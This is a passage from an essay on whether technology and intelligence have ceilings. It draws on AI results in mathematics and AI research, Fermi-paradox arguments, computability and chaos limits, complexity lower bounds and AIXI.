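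Huebner mentioned that his data could instead mean people were approaching the limits of the human brain. If so, he wrote, artificial intelligence might raise the rate of innovation again.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is the first field in which AI has clearly done this. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than had been resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

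An older count, AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, suggests a similar normal pace. It used conjectures listed on Wikipedia and found that about half were proved within 100 years, with a constant chance of a proof each year. At that rate, 100 open problems should produce about one solution every 18 months, or 0.35 in six months. The actual figure was about 90 times higher. The two lists differ, and AI Impacts warns that its own is probably biased, but no plausible bias is large enough to explain that gap.

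Few of the results came from just finding an exception to a conjecture. Among the top 300 problems, such counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The most famous success was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic found the proof in November using its model Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of code, and independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several proof-checking programs.

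In October OpenAI published results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given to an unreleased model. The success rate was about 9 percent, on problems that experts had failed to solve, some of them for decades. The solutions often took little computing power. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the average solution took as much as three hours of reasoning by the company's public models.

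So mathematics was nowhere near a ceiling when human progress on its famous problems was slow. The proofs existed, but the ability to find them was scarce. This is direct evidence against concluding that ideas are running out because people struggle to find them. Huebner drew that conclusion when he took the falling rate of innovation per person as a sign of a limit.

The evidence is less informative about technology. A computer can check a formal proof without building anything, so a model can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that works. An engineer, by contrast, has to find out whether a new battery lasts ten years and whether anyone can afford it. Understanding AI also raises the possibility that the ability behind these proofs does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Models could then prove the hardest theorems and still struggle to plan a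 wedding.

Theorems about technology don't always improve it either. Multiplying tables of numbers takes up much of the world's computing, and one of OpenAI's October results lowers the number of steps needed to multiply two *n*-by-*n* tables to about *n*^2.25. The method taught in schools takes *n*³. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) quotes an assessment that nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice. Such results describe what happens as *n* grows without limit, and the advantage may appear only for tables far larger than any computer can hold.

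Some mathematicians also suspect that the number of solutions overstates their value. After an earlier OpenAI result in September, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter warning that using open problems to test models could close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or understanding. People can use a technology without understanding why it works, as they did with the manioc recipe, but researchers need techniques and questions to find the next result. Willison's weblog carries a related warning that good open problems are being used up without being replaced and may become scarce. Six months is too short a time to tell whether the pace will last or whether models have quickly solved the problems that suited them.

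### Has AI sped up AI research?

AI research is a better guide to technology than pure mathematics because it depends on experiments, although these run on computers. Its output is also measurable. Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of text, and the model's *loss* falls as it gives more probability to the correct next piece.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* published the company's record of this loss, measured on its own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. Models began to produce major results in mathematics when it reached about 0.76. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. In OpenAI's record, the loss then fell much faster in 2026.

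Faster progress doesn't necessarily mean higher research productivity, because effort may have risen too. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. The measurement is also somewhat uncertain. Mowshowitz reports that the sample of text behind the figures is small and that Ord suspects an artefact, though Mowshowitz thinks that unlikely.

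The loss must also have a lower limit, since nobody can predict text perfectly, but OpenAI doesn't know what that limit is. It expects progress to look slower as models approach the limit, even if each small reduction in loss then brings a larger improvement in ability.

Google DeepMind looked for a speed-up in its own work in October 2026 and did not find a statistically significant one. The Russian technology site iXBT gives the figures in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). AI wrote more than 75 percent of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of changes still needed human work, and people chose the research directions and designed the experiments. An internal index based on 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before. That is 30 percent faster, but the data fit both no acceleration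 and a moderate one.

By the end of November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was saying that the company was progressing faster because AI was helping to build its new models, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). Newer models may have changed the situation in two months. But he was speaking while his company competed for customers and investors, and the October report was supported by numbers.

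METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found a larger effect at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimates that capabilities there have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the increase to AI's work on AI research. The low end of that range matches DeepMind's 30 percent, so the two companies' results conflict less than the headlines suggest.

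A smaller METR experiment measured research productivity directly. Volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and over 82 improvements they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that each further 1 percent gain cost about $2,500 in human work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per attempt. The best two achieved gains of 1 and 1.5 percent, and above a budget of $3,300 no model was better value than people. The models started from a program that people had already improved 78 times, when the easy gains were gone. Labs have since released much stronger models, so these figures are already out of date.

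Real projects are messier than such contests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI can complete inside those companies are far shorter than benchmark trends suggest, and that the gap is growing.

### What more research effort could buy

Jones's equation gives a way to think about what happens if AI does become a good general researcher. The number of researchers would no longer depend on population. Ord describes a version in which AI does all the research and *A* stands for the efficiency of AI software. With a fixed amount of computing power *C*, the amount of research labour is *L* = *CA*, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many copies. Substituting this gives

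d*A*/d*t* = *δC*^*λ* *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*).

Growth now speeds up if *λ* is larger than *β* and slows down if *λ* is smaller. The same diminishing returns that would slow a fixed number of human researchers could therefore be too weak to slow AI software, if its *β* is closer to that of chips (0.2) than to that of the whole economy (3).

For technology in general, the higher figure is the safer assumption, but it still allows a great deal of progress. In the earlier example, *β* is 3 and technology grows by 1 percent a year. If research effort suddenly rose a thousandfold and then stayed constant, growth would be extremely fast at first and then slow as ideas got harder to find. It would take about 33 years to fall back to 1 percent a year, and by then technology would have improved tenfold. Without the extra effort, the same improvement would take more than 33,000 years. The calculation assumes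 that the additional researchers are as useful in a laboratory or a factory as they are at a desk, and the results in mathematics are not evidence that they are.

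## Does the lack of visible alien civilisations point to a ceiling?

Research trends cover a few centuries on one planet, so they can't show how far technology could get in a million years. Alien civilisations, if any exist, might show this. The average rocky planet in the Milky Way is about seven billion years old, and Crawford (2026) calculates in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* that alien civilisations should have an average head start of 2.5 billion years on us. If nothing stops technology from improving, some of them should long ago have settled the galaxy or enclosed stars to collect their light. Astronomers have found no sign of either.

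This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked over lunch in 1950 where everybody was. It rests on five assumptions:

- Civilisations arise often, and many are much older than ours.
- Some last long enough to spread.
- Technology can improve until a civilisation is able to cross the galaxy or enclose stars.
- Some of those that can do this choose to.
- We would notice.

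At least one of these must be false. A ceiling on technology would make the third false, but the silence alone doesn't show which is false.

The failure of radio searches to find alien civilisations is weak evidence of a ceiling. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) reports that most researchers in the field are not puzzled by it, because the searches have covered so little. It is more surprising that no alien civilisation has taken over Earth. Even at 1 percent of the speed of light, a civilisation could cross the galaxy in about ten million years, and the galaxy is over ten billion years old. Other galaxies look empty too. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) cites a survey of 100,000 galaxies that found no civilisation using more than 85 percent of its galaxy's starlight.

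### Corbet's modest plateau

The astrophysicist Robin Corbet thinks the least exotic explanation is the likeliest. Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, starts from two premises:

1. Every civilisation reaches a limit, particularly in how much energy it uses. Aliens may be far more advanced than people are, but they have made no further leap comparable to harnessing electricity, and they don't use unknown laws of physics.
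2. The galaxy contains a modest number of civilisations at around this limit.

Corbet's rough figure is 100,000 civilisations. He reasons that the number must be far above one, or humanity would be special, and far below the ten billion or so stars he considers suitable. He takes the midpoint between these two numbers on a logarithmic scale, √(1 × 10¹⁰) = 10⁵, rather than estimating the figure from data.

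Some of his reasons for a limit come from contested evidence that innovation is slowing, such as the reported decline in disruptive papers and patents. He also cites the slowing of Moore's law, but that may be a limit of silicon chips rather than of technology as a whole. Energy use per person in the United States has fallen since 1979, which he takes as a sign that a civilisation with a stable population may not want much more power. But a few decades in one country are weak evidence of what every civilisation would want over millions of years.

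Corbet also doubts that solving the remaining puzzles of physics, such as the nature of dark matter, would lead to new technology. He may be right, but enclosing a star requires no new physics, so this doesn't explain why technology would stop at a level as low as he proposes. Waste heat, another reason he gives, limits energy use much more on a planet than in space.

The limit also has to hold almost without exception. Suppose each of 100,000 civilisations had one chance in 10,000 of getting past the plateau and settling the galaxy. The chance that none did would be

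(1 − 1/10,000)^100,000 ≈ e⁻¹⁰,

or about 1 in 22,000. Corbet answers that a limit on what science can do with the physical world would apply to everyone. That is true of a hard limit. A practical plateau could easily vary from one civilisation to another.

### Why would nobody send probes?

Corbet accepts that even near-future technology might reach the nearest stars, though slowly. A civilisation would then need to launch only a few self-replicating probes, which would build copies of themselves from local materials and send them on to other stars. His ceiling does not clearly rule these probes out, so he adds two reasons a civilisation might stop sending them. It might fear that they would turn dangerous, or it might get bored, because after meeting enough civilisations stuck on the same plateau it would learn little from finding another.

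In his illustrative model, a civilisation loses interest after meeting 100 others. If its probes spread at a thousandth of the speed of light, meeting that many takes about 1.85 million years. By then the probes have travelled 1,800 light years and explored 0.1 percent of the galaxy.

This creates a problem for Corbet. If each of the 100,000 civilisations explored 0.1 percent of the galaxy, the explored regions would add up to 100 times the galaxy's volume, and probes from about 100 civilisations should have come through our neighbourhood. Many civilisations might not bother to explore once another's probes had found them, but those probes would still have come. Yet Corbet says that an alien artefact in the solar system would disprove his hypothesis, as would a powerful radio beacon or a Dyson sphere, a structure that encloses a star to collect its energy.

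Corbet's better answer is that civilisations may pick up each other's stray radio signals before anyone builds such probes. Astronomers may soon be able to test this with the Square Kilometre Array, a radio telescope under construction that might detect a planet like Earth from 650 light years away. By his figures, about ten civilisations should be within that distance. If the telescope detects none, civilisations must either be rarer than he thinks or emit much weaker radio signals than Earth does.

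### Six hours of sunlight

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculate that known physics would let a civilisation spread through its own galaxy and to millions of others. Their plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Robots use the power to mine the planet and turn the material into solar collectors, which they launch into orbit around the Sun. The collectors beam back energy for faster mining. If each batch takes five years to process, Mercury is completely dismantled in 31 years, with most of the material removed in the last four.

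The finished swarm turns a third of the Sun's output into useful power, and launchers convert half of that into the motion of probes. Each probe carries a 30-gram replicator and a fusion rocket to slow it down on arrival. It weighs 15 tonnes in total and travels at 80 percent of the speed of light. Sending two to each of about 760 million galaxies takes

(1.5 × 10⁹ probes × 9 × 10²⁰ joules) ÷ (6.3 × 10²⁵ watts) ≈ 21,600 seconds,

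or six hours.

By the same calculation, a civilisation that set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from any of about 2.6 million galaxies. To explain why none has, a ceiling would have to have stopped civilisations in all of those galaxies too.

Armstrong and Sandberg think their weakest assumptions are those about rockets and dust. For a slower fission-powered probe, halving the fuel's efficiency would raise the launch mass from about 31 tonnes to over 9,000. Even then, launching the whole fleet would use about a week of the swarm's energy output. Dust is a more serious problem, because if there were ten times as many large particles between galaxies as they assume, probes would have difficulty getting beyond the nearest galaxies.

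The replicator seems to me an even weaker point. Nobody knows how to build a 30-gram machine that can land on an asteroid and start an industry. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that an acorn weighing about a gram builds a tree that makes more acorns. But an acorn needs soil, water and air. They also consider a 500-tonne replicator, based on a 1980 design. Launching those would take 11,400 years of the swarm's power instead of six hours, but 11,400 years is still very short compared with the age of the galaxy.

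The calculation is good evidence against a hard limit that would keep every civilisation at home. It is weaker evidence against a practical plateau, because a design can be consistent with physics and still be too difficult for anyone to build. Armstrong and Sandberg accept that there might be a fundamental limit to automation, or to how long machines can keep working, but they see no theoretical reason to expect one.

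### Civilisations may be rare

Estimates of how many civilisations exist usually start from the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake proposed in 1961. It multiplies the rate at which stars form by the fraction with planets, the fraction of suitable planets that develop life, and so on, and finally by how long a detectable civilisation lasts. Sandberg and colleagues argue that the Fermi paradox comes from using a single best guess for each factor.

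"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a simple example. Suppose the chance of a civilisation arising at a star is the product of nine factors, each somewhere between 0 and 0.2. Setting all nine to the middle value of 0.1 gives one chance in a billion per star, or an average of 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. The probability of an empty galaxy is then about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if each factor is drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21 percent of the time. The average is still 100, because a few galaxies with many civilisations raise it.

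The real uncertainties are far larger, especially about how easily life begins. Sandberg and colleagues think reasonable estimates of this could differ by 200 orders of magnitude. Before accounting for the lack of visible alien civilisations, they put the probability that humanity is alone in the galaxy at 52 percent, and alone in the observable universe at 38 percent. Accounting for it raises the first probability to between 53 and 99.6 percent and the second to between 39 and 85 percent, depending on which observations they include.

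Corbet rejects this explanation because it would make humanity extraordinary. But our own existence is poor evidence that civilisations are common, because anyone who asks whether they are must live on a planet where one arose, even if it is the only such planet.

Mills and colleagues challenge a different argument that civilisations are rare. The physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans appeared late in the period when Earth can support life, and inferred that evolution had to get through some very improbable steps. Mills and colleagues suggest instead that complex life had to wait for the environment to change, and that humans evolved soon after conditions allowed it, though they don't claim to have refuted Carter. If they are right, civilisations could be common, and we would need another explanation for not seeing any.

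### Short lives and quiet ones

Civilisations might also be common but short-lived. Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, assume a million Earth-like planets that each produce one civilisation at some point in five billion years. If civilisations last *L* years on average, the number alive at once is

*N* = 1,000,000 × *L*/5,000,000,000.

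*L* can be at most about 5,000 years if humanity is the only civilisation now. Rahvar and Rouhani stress that this upper bound rests on optimistic assumptions about life and is not a prediction.

A short average lifetime for civilisations isn't enough to explain the silence, because one surviving civilisation could settle the galaxy. Sandberg and colleagues point out that the paradox would remain even if 99 percent of civilisations destroyed themselves. Berezin (2019), in *Solving the Fermi paradox without assumptions*, proposes that every growing civilisation collapses when one owner gathers all its resources so tightly that they form a black hole. This is very speculative, and it requires the richest member of every civilisation to end up with everything.

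Other explanations depend on what civilisations want or can sustain. According to Universe Today's *A Brief-ish History of SETI. Part VII*, Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum argued in 2009 that exponential growth may not be sustainable for any civilisation. A civilisation that avoided collapse by growing slowly might never become visible, even if it had the technology to do so.

Armstrong and Sandberg doubt that everyone would hold back. Any civilisation probably contains some group that wants to explore or escape its rulers, and as energy becomes plentiful, that group needs a smaller share of it. Sergey Ivliev's idea of quiet expansion avoids this objection by supposing that civilisations do spread, but with probes too small to see. According to Universe Today's *The Rise of Space AI Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, sending a 10-kilogram probe to another star at 1 percent of the speed of light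 would take about 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, which a large power station produces in about half a day.

The silence could even result from very fast progress. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, supposes that people can detect a civilisation only while its technology is between two levels, *K*min and *K*max. If technology grows at a rate *α*, this lasts for

*τ* = (1/*α*) ln(*K*max/*K*min).

If the upper level is a million times the lower and technology doubles every five years, the civilisation is visible for only about 100 years. This may explain why we haven't heard radio signals, but it doesn't explain why no aliens have settled Earth. *SETI's blind spot* (2026), a later paper by Garrett, recommends looking for waste heat because any large use of energy produces it, whatever the technology.

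### How much can the silence raise the probability of a ceiling?

Bayes' theorem gives a way to work this out. Let

- *c* be the probability, before considering the silence, of a ceiling that stops every civilisation from spreading visibly
- *r* be the probability that civilisations are too rare for us to see any
- *s* be the chance of silence if neither is true, for example because civilisations are short-lived or quiet.

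Assume that *c* and *r* are independent, and that a ceiling or rarity would each guarantee silence. Then

P(ceiling, given silence) = *c* ÷ [*c* + (1 − *c*)(*r* + (1 − *r*)*s*)].

The table starts with a 20 percent probability of a ceiling. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Probability that civilisations are rare (*r*) | Ceiling after silence, *s* = 0 | *s* = 10% | *s* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
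| 0% | 100% | 71% | 33% |
| 10% | 71% | 57% | 31% |
| 50% | 33% | 31% | 25% |
| 90% | 22% | 22% | 21% |

If *r* is 50 percent, close to the figure from Sandberg and colleagues, and *s* is 10 percent, the silence raises the probability of a ceiling from 20 to 31 percent and the probability of rarity from 50 to 78 percent. Both rise by a factor of about 1.6 because both explain the silence equally well. However small *s* is, the silence can multiply the odds of a ceiling by at most 1/*r*, which is 2 here.

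A much more detailed model gives a similar result. *Where is everybody?* (Claude, 2026), an analysis by Anthropic's AI model, simulated two million universes and compared them with what astronomers have observed. The comparison raised the probability that other civilisations exist in the galaxy but none has kept spreading from 10 to 16 percent, and the probability that we are alone from 47 to 73 percent. The evidence ruled out only obvious settlement, so the relative probabilities of the other explanations barely changed.

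If astronomers found that life had begun independently on several nearby planets, rarity would become less plausible. Lowering *r* from 50 to 10 percent in the example raises the probability of a ceiling from 31 to 57 percent.

If a ceiling on technology explains the lack of visible alien civilisations, it could still be far above present human technology. A civilisation could use a million times as much energy as humanity does now and still capture only about one part in 19 million of the light from a star like the Sun, too little for today's telescopes to notice. A machine far more intelligent than people might need much less energy than that, so the lack of visible civilisations is almost no evidence that such a machine is impossible.

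## Is there a ceiling on intelligence, and how far above humans is it?

Mathematicians have proved that some problems can't be solved by any mind that works by following rules, however much energy or time it has. These limits apply to people as well as machines, so they don't show how far machines could surpass people. That depends on the kind of problem, and in some games machines can't surpass people at all.

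### Problems that no method can solve

In 1936 Turing proved that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose such a method, *H*, existed. A programmer could then write a program, *D*, that applies *H* to *D*'s own code, then runs forever if *H* predicts that *D* will stop, and stops if *H* predicts that *D* will run forever. *H* is wrong either way, so no such method can exist.

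Five years earlier, the logician Kurt Gödel had shown that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements that nobody can prove or disprove from those axioms. In *Dual Computational Horizons*, Ganguly (2025) points out that more computing power does not remove this limit.

Both theorems leave plenty of room for better minds, because many individual cases of an unsolvable problem can be solved. For example, researchers have long studied the most steps that the simplest kinds of program can run before stopping. For programs with five internal states, the answer is 47,176,870, but no one proved this until 2024. A more capable mind could settle more of these cases than people can, but not all of them.

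### Perfect play

Noughts and crosses has a ceiling that most children reach. If both sides play perfectly, the game is a draw, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw against a careful ten-year-old. Draughts, or checkers, is much harder, with about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. In 2007, after 18 years of work, Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta proved that perfect play in draughts also leads to a draw. The best human player, the mathematician and world champion Marion Tinsley, was already close to that ceiling, losing fewer than ten serious games in over 40 years.

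Nobody has solved chess, and perhaps nobody ever will, because finding perfect moves would require exhaustively searching a vast number of possible games. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that even a superintelligence could not play provably perfect chess.

This hardly limits how well a machine can play. Magnus Carlsen's highest Elo rating was 2,882, while the best programs rate around 3,600, although the two lists are not strictly comparable. A player rated 700 points below an opponent can expect to score

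1/(1 + 10^(700/400)) ≈ 0.017

points per game, or fewer than two points in a hundred games. So the ceiling in chess is far above the best human, even though nobody knows exactly where it is.

Ord notes that even an optimal reasoner could lose an unbalanced game. A chess grandmaster with an extra queen and plenty of time would almost always win, however intelligent the opponent. Smaller handicaps are less decisive, and programs have beaten grandmasters in fast games after giving up a knight.

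### Weather and other things that are hard to predict

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If *ε* is the error in measuring the starting state, *δ* the largest error a forecaster can accept, *λ* the rate at which errors grow and *C* a constant, Ganguly gives the time before a forecast becomes useless as

*T* = (1/*λ*) ln(*δ*/*Cε*).

If errors double every two days and a forecast is useless once its error has grown a hundredfold, the forecast lasts 2 × log₂ 100, or about 13 days. Making the measurements a thousand times more accurate adds only 20 days.

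This formula sets no final limit, because better measurements always extend the forecast a little. But in 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that in the atmosphere, errors in small features, such as single clouds, grow much faster than errors in large storms and then spread to the storms. Each improvement in the measurements therefore adds less time than the one before. If the first halving of the error added a day, the next half a day and the next a quarter, all the halvings together could never add more than two days. Lorenz's work led to the common estimate that nobody can forecast the weather in detail more than about two weeks ahead.

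Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim of the University of Washington tested that estimate in 2025 with GraphCast, a weather model that Google DeepMind had trained on past weather. For forecasts from 2020, they used the weather that followed to calculate small corrections to each starting state. These corrections reduced the average error after ten days by 86 percent, and the forecasts remained somewhat useful for more than 30 days.

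Those corrections relied on hindsight, so no forecaster could have made them at the time. Some of them also compensated for flaws in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim put the same corrected starting states into another model, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21 percent. Models of this kind may also miss the effect Lorenz described. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig found that very small errors grew much too slowly in Pangu-Weather. Vonich and Hakim's experiment makes the two-week figure less certain, but it doesn't show that anyone can forecast further ahead with real measurements.

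Ganguly adds that no reasoning system can work out, for every chaotic system, how far ahead it can predict. In practice, forecasters estimate this limit by comparing old forecasts with what happened.

Missing information limits any mind even when nothing is chaotic. Nobody can deduce a randomly chosen password, and the big open questions in physics can face the same limit. If two theories both fit every experiment so far, even flawless calculation cannot show which is true, and somebody has to do a new experiment. AI has done much better on well-defined problems. Understanding AI's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* describes a test that the physicist Suvrat Raju built from his colleagues' unpublished results, each of which would take a leading expert about a day to derive. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right, at an average cost of under $3 each. Its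 score seemed lower at first, but the model then found errors in the human answers. Raju does not plan a harder version, because his colleagues had already given him the hardest well-defined problems they could.

### Assumed limits and proven limits

People have often mistaken the best method they knew for the best possible method. According to The Conversation's *We've found a quicker way to multiply really big numbers*, the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured in about 1956 that multiplying two *N*-digit numbers takes at least about *N*² steps, as long multiplication does. He thought that if there were a shortcut, somebody would have found it in thousands of years. In 1960 Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student, found one. For thousand-digit numbers, his method needs about 17 times fewer multiplications than long multiplication.

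In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen made a better guess, that *N* log *N* steps would be enough and that no method could use fewer. Mathematicians found a method that takes *N* log *N* steps in 2019, but in October 2026 an OpenAI model found one that takes slightly fewer. Mowshowitz quotes an assessment that very few people would have predicted this.

The Fourier transform, which splits a signal such as a sound into its component frequencies, has a similar history. The standard fast method dates from 1965 and takes about *n* log *n* steps for a signal with *n* measurements. OpenAI's model beat that slightly in October too. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that in November the model produced a faster method and a proof of how fast any such method can be. For circuits that only add numbers and multiply them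 by constants, the limit is about *n*√(log *n*) operations. With a million measurements, log *n* is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so, ignoring constant factors, the method engineers had used for 60 years was within a factor of five of the limit.

For multiplying tables of numbers, known as matrices, the assumption had been too optimistic. Two *n*-by-*n* tables have a product with *n*² entries, and many mathematicians thought the number of steps might come down almost to *n*². OpenAI proved in November that it can't. According to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), on the Russian site iXBT, every exact method needs at least

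*n*^(9/4)/2

multiplications or divisions, even if additions and subtractions are free. The method from October comes as close as anyone likes to the power of 9/4, so the two results settle the exponent. The limit is still loose for small tables. For 4-by-4 tables it guarantees only that at least 12 multiplications are necessary, while the best known method for complex numbers, found by Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve in 2025, uses 48.

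Proofs like this are rare. The researchers Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed that OpenAI's argument also shows that any logic circuit checking a list for repeated items must grow faster than the list. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* explains that, for comparable problems, researchers had previously proved only that circuits must grow in proportion to their input.

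Computer scientists had filled the gap with assumptions such as the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says roughly that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with the number of unknowns. Hundreds of papers relied on the hypothesis, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, and OpenAI proved it false in October.

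Even a proven limit applies only to the exact task in the theorem. The 9/4 result covers exact answers for all possible tables, but neural networks already use rounded numbers and could sometimes skip part of the multiplication. A mind that reaches such a limit can often use a good approximation or solve a different problem.

### A scale with an unreachable top

Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter turned the idea of intelligence as success in many environments into a formula. The *Legg–Hutter score* of an agent is

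*Υ* = Σ 2^(−*K*) *V*,

where the sum runs over every task that a computer could simulate. *V* is the agent's expected total reward in a task, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. A task that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. Simple tasks therefore matter most, but an agent needs to do well in a huge variety of them to get a high score.

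Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible score, which he called *AIXI*. It works as follows:

1. AIXI considers every program that could be producing what it observes.
2. It gives shorter programs more weight and drops those that contradict its observations.
3. It chooses the action with the highest expected long-run reward, averaged over the programs that remain.

If AIXI has seen the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8, it gives most weight to programs that continue with 10, because a program that jumps to 517 would need extra instructions. It also explores without anyone telling it to, since learning how the world works usually leads to higher rewards later.

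Nobody can build AIXI, because some of the programs it considers run forever without producing anything, and Turing proved that no method can identify them all. Programmers can write approximations that improve with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues say that the resources the simplest ones need for each further gain grow very rapidly.

Even AIXI would have to learn from experience, though on average it would need fewer observations than any other agent. It does best on average, not in every environment, so it could still choose wrongly on its first move and be destroyed.

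The score is less useful for measuring how far humans are from the maximum, because nobody has calculated it for a human and it depends on the programming language used to measure how simple a task is. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a sufficiently strange choice of language can give almost any agent a near-maximum score. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use the scale only informally.

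Ord points out a related problem with measures of ability. A system that goes from 99 percent reliability to 99.99 percent can work a hundred times longer between failures, even though its reliability already seemed near the ceiling. At 100 percent, that time would be infinite. METR's *time horizon*, which measures AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete would take people, behaves somewhat like the time between failures. Even an infinite time horizon would mean only that a system was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test.

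### Would machines level off near the human level?

Genewein and colleagues think this is unlikely. They would call a system superintelligent only if it could outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and do so about ten times faster.

They give several reasons why AI could get that far. A program thinks faster on a faster computer, but a person can't speed up their brain this way. AI systems can also have much larger memories and read several books in seconds. Developers can copy a trained system exactly, including everything it has learned, whereas each child has to learn from scratch. Copies can share what they learn without putting it into words.

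The argument therefore doesn't require any single AI to become a genius. If progress stopped when each system was about as capable as an average person, companies could still run more and faster copies. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending 2.5-fold and software efficiency threefold, which together comes to

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 ≈ 11

times a year. They round this down to ten. If it continued for a decade, the resources that run one copy today would run ten billion.

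Ten billion copies may be worth far less than ten billion people, though. In Henrich's model of cultural learning, a group gains when its members make different mistakes, but identical programs are likely to make similar ones. Genewein and colleagues leave open how much a group of near-identical systems can do beyond what one can.

The report also describes a possible barrier, proposed by Alexander Lerchner, one of its authors. Today's models learn mostly from text in which people have already worked out concepts such as force and electric charge, and Lerchner thinks such models may be unable to form new concepts of this kind. According to the report, a modern AI model trained only on what people knew before Newton would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. That is probably right, but no person from that time could have done so either. It took people more than two centuries after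 Newton, with many experiments and new concepts along the way. The thought experiment shows that discovery needs time and contact with the world, not that machines are worse at forming concepts than individual people are.

Genewein and colleagues expect no plateau near the human level, but they say a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. It would face the mathematical limits already described, the speed of light and Landauer's limit. It would also have to wait for experiments to run and factories to be built. They don't think we can tell from these limits whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, because an approximate solution may exist even when an exact one is out of reach. Often the only way to learn how good an approximation can be is to find it and try it.

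### Open-ended problems

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2026) is more doubtful about what extra intelligence can do outside well-defined problems. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, he gives the example of choosing a product. A buyer might care about price, safety, looks, reliability, sustainability and much else. Even with a fixed list of 24 criteria, nobody could say exactly how elegant or safe each product is, or how much each criterion should count. In the real world the list never ends, and the criteria affect one another.

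This leads to a *combinatorial explosion*. With 24 factors that can each take two values, there are about 17 million combinations, and every further factor doubles the number. Heylighen concludes that no physical computer could work out the value of every outcome in an open-ended situation. His argument also implies steeply diminishing returns to computing power, at least for a machine that checks every combination. A million times more power would let it handle only about 20 more factors.

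But people can't check every combination either. They still run companies and choose washing machines, by ignoring most of the possibilities and concentrating on what seems relevant. Heylighen thinks language models can do this too, because they have learned human judgements about relevance from text. If so, a machine could improve at open-ended problems by getting better at picking out what is relevant, just as chess programs improved by learning which moves to ignore. The combinatorial explosion rules out perfect decisions, but it is no reason to think that human decisions are close to the best achievable.

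Improving that sense of relevance may be slow where nobody can tell good decisions from bad ones. A game of chess gives a program a clear result within minutes, but a government may wait 20 years to see the results of its education policy, and even then cannot be sure that the policy caused them. Heylighen's view is therefore more plausible as an explanation of why progress might slow in politics or business than as evidence of a ceiling there.

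### Can humans already understand everything?

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that humans are "universal explainers", so no mind could have ideas that people are unable to understand. He builds on Turing's discovery that digital computers are universal, and holds that the ability to create explanations is universal in a similar way. In his view, a brain either has this ability or lacks it, and people have it while apes do not. A machine could then be faster than people and remember more, but people can use computers to add to their own speed and memory.

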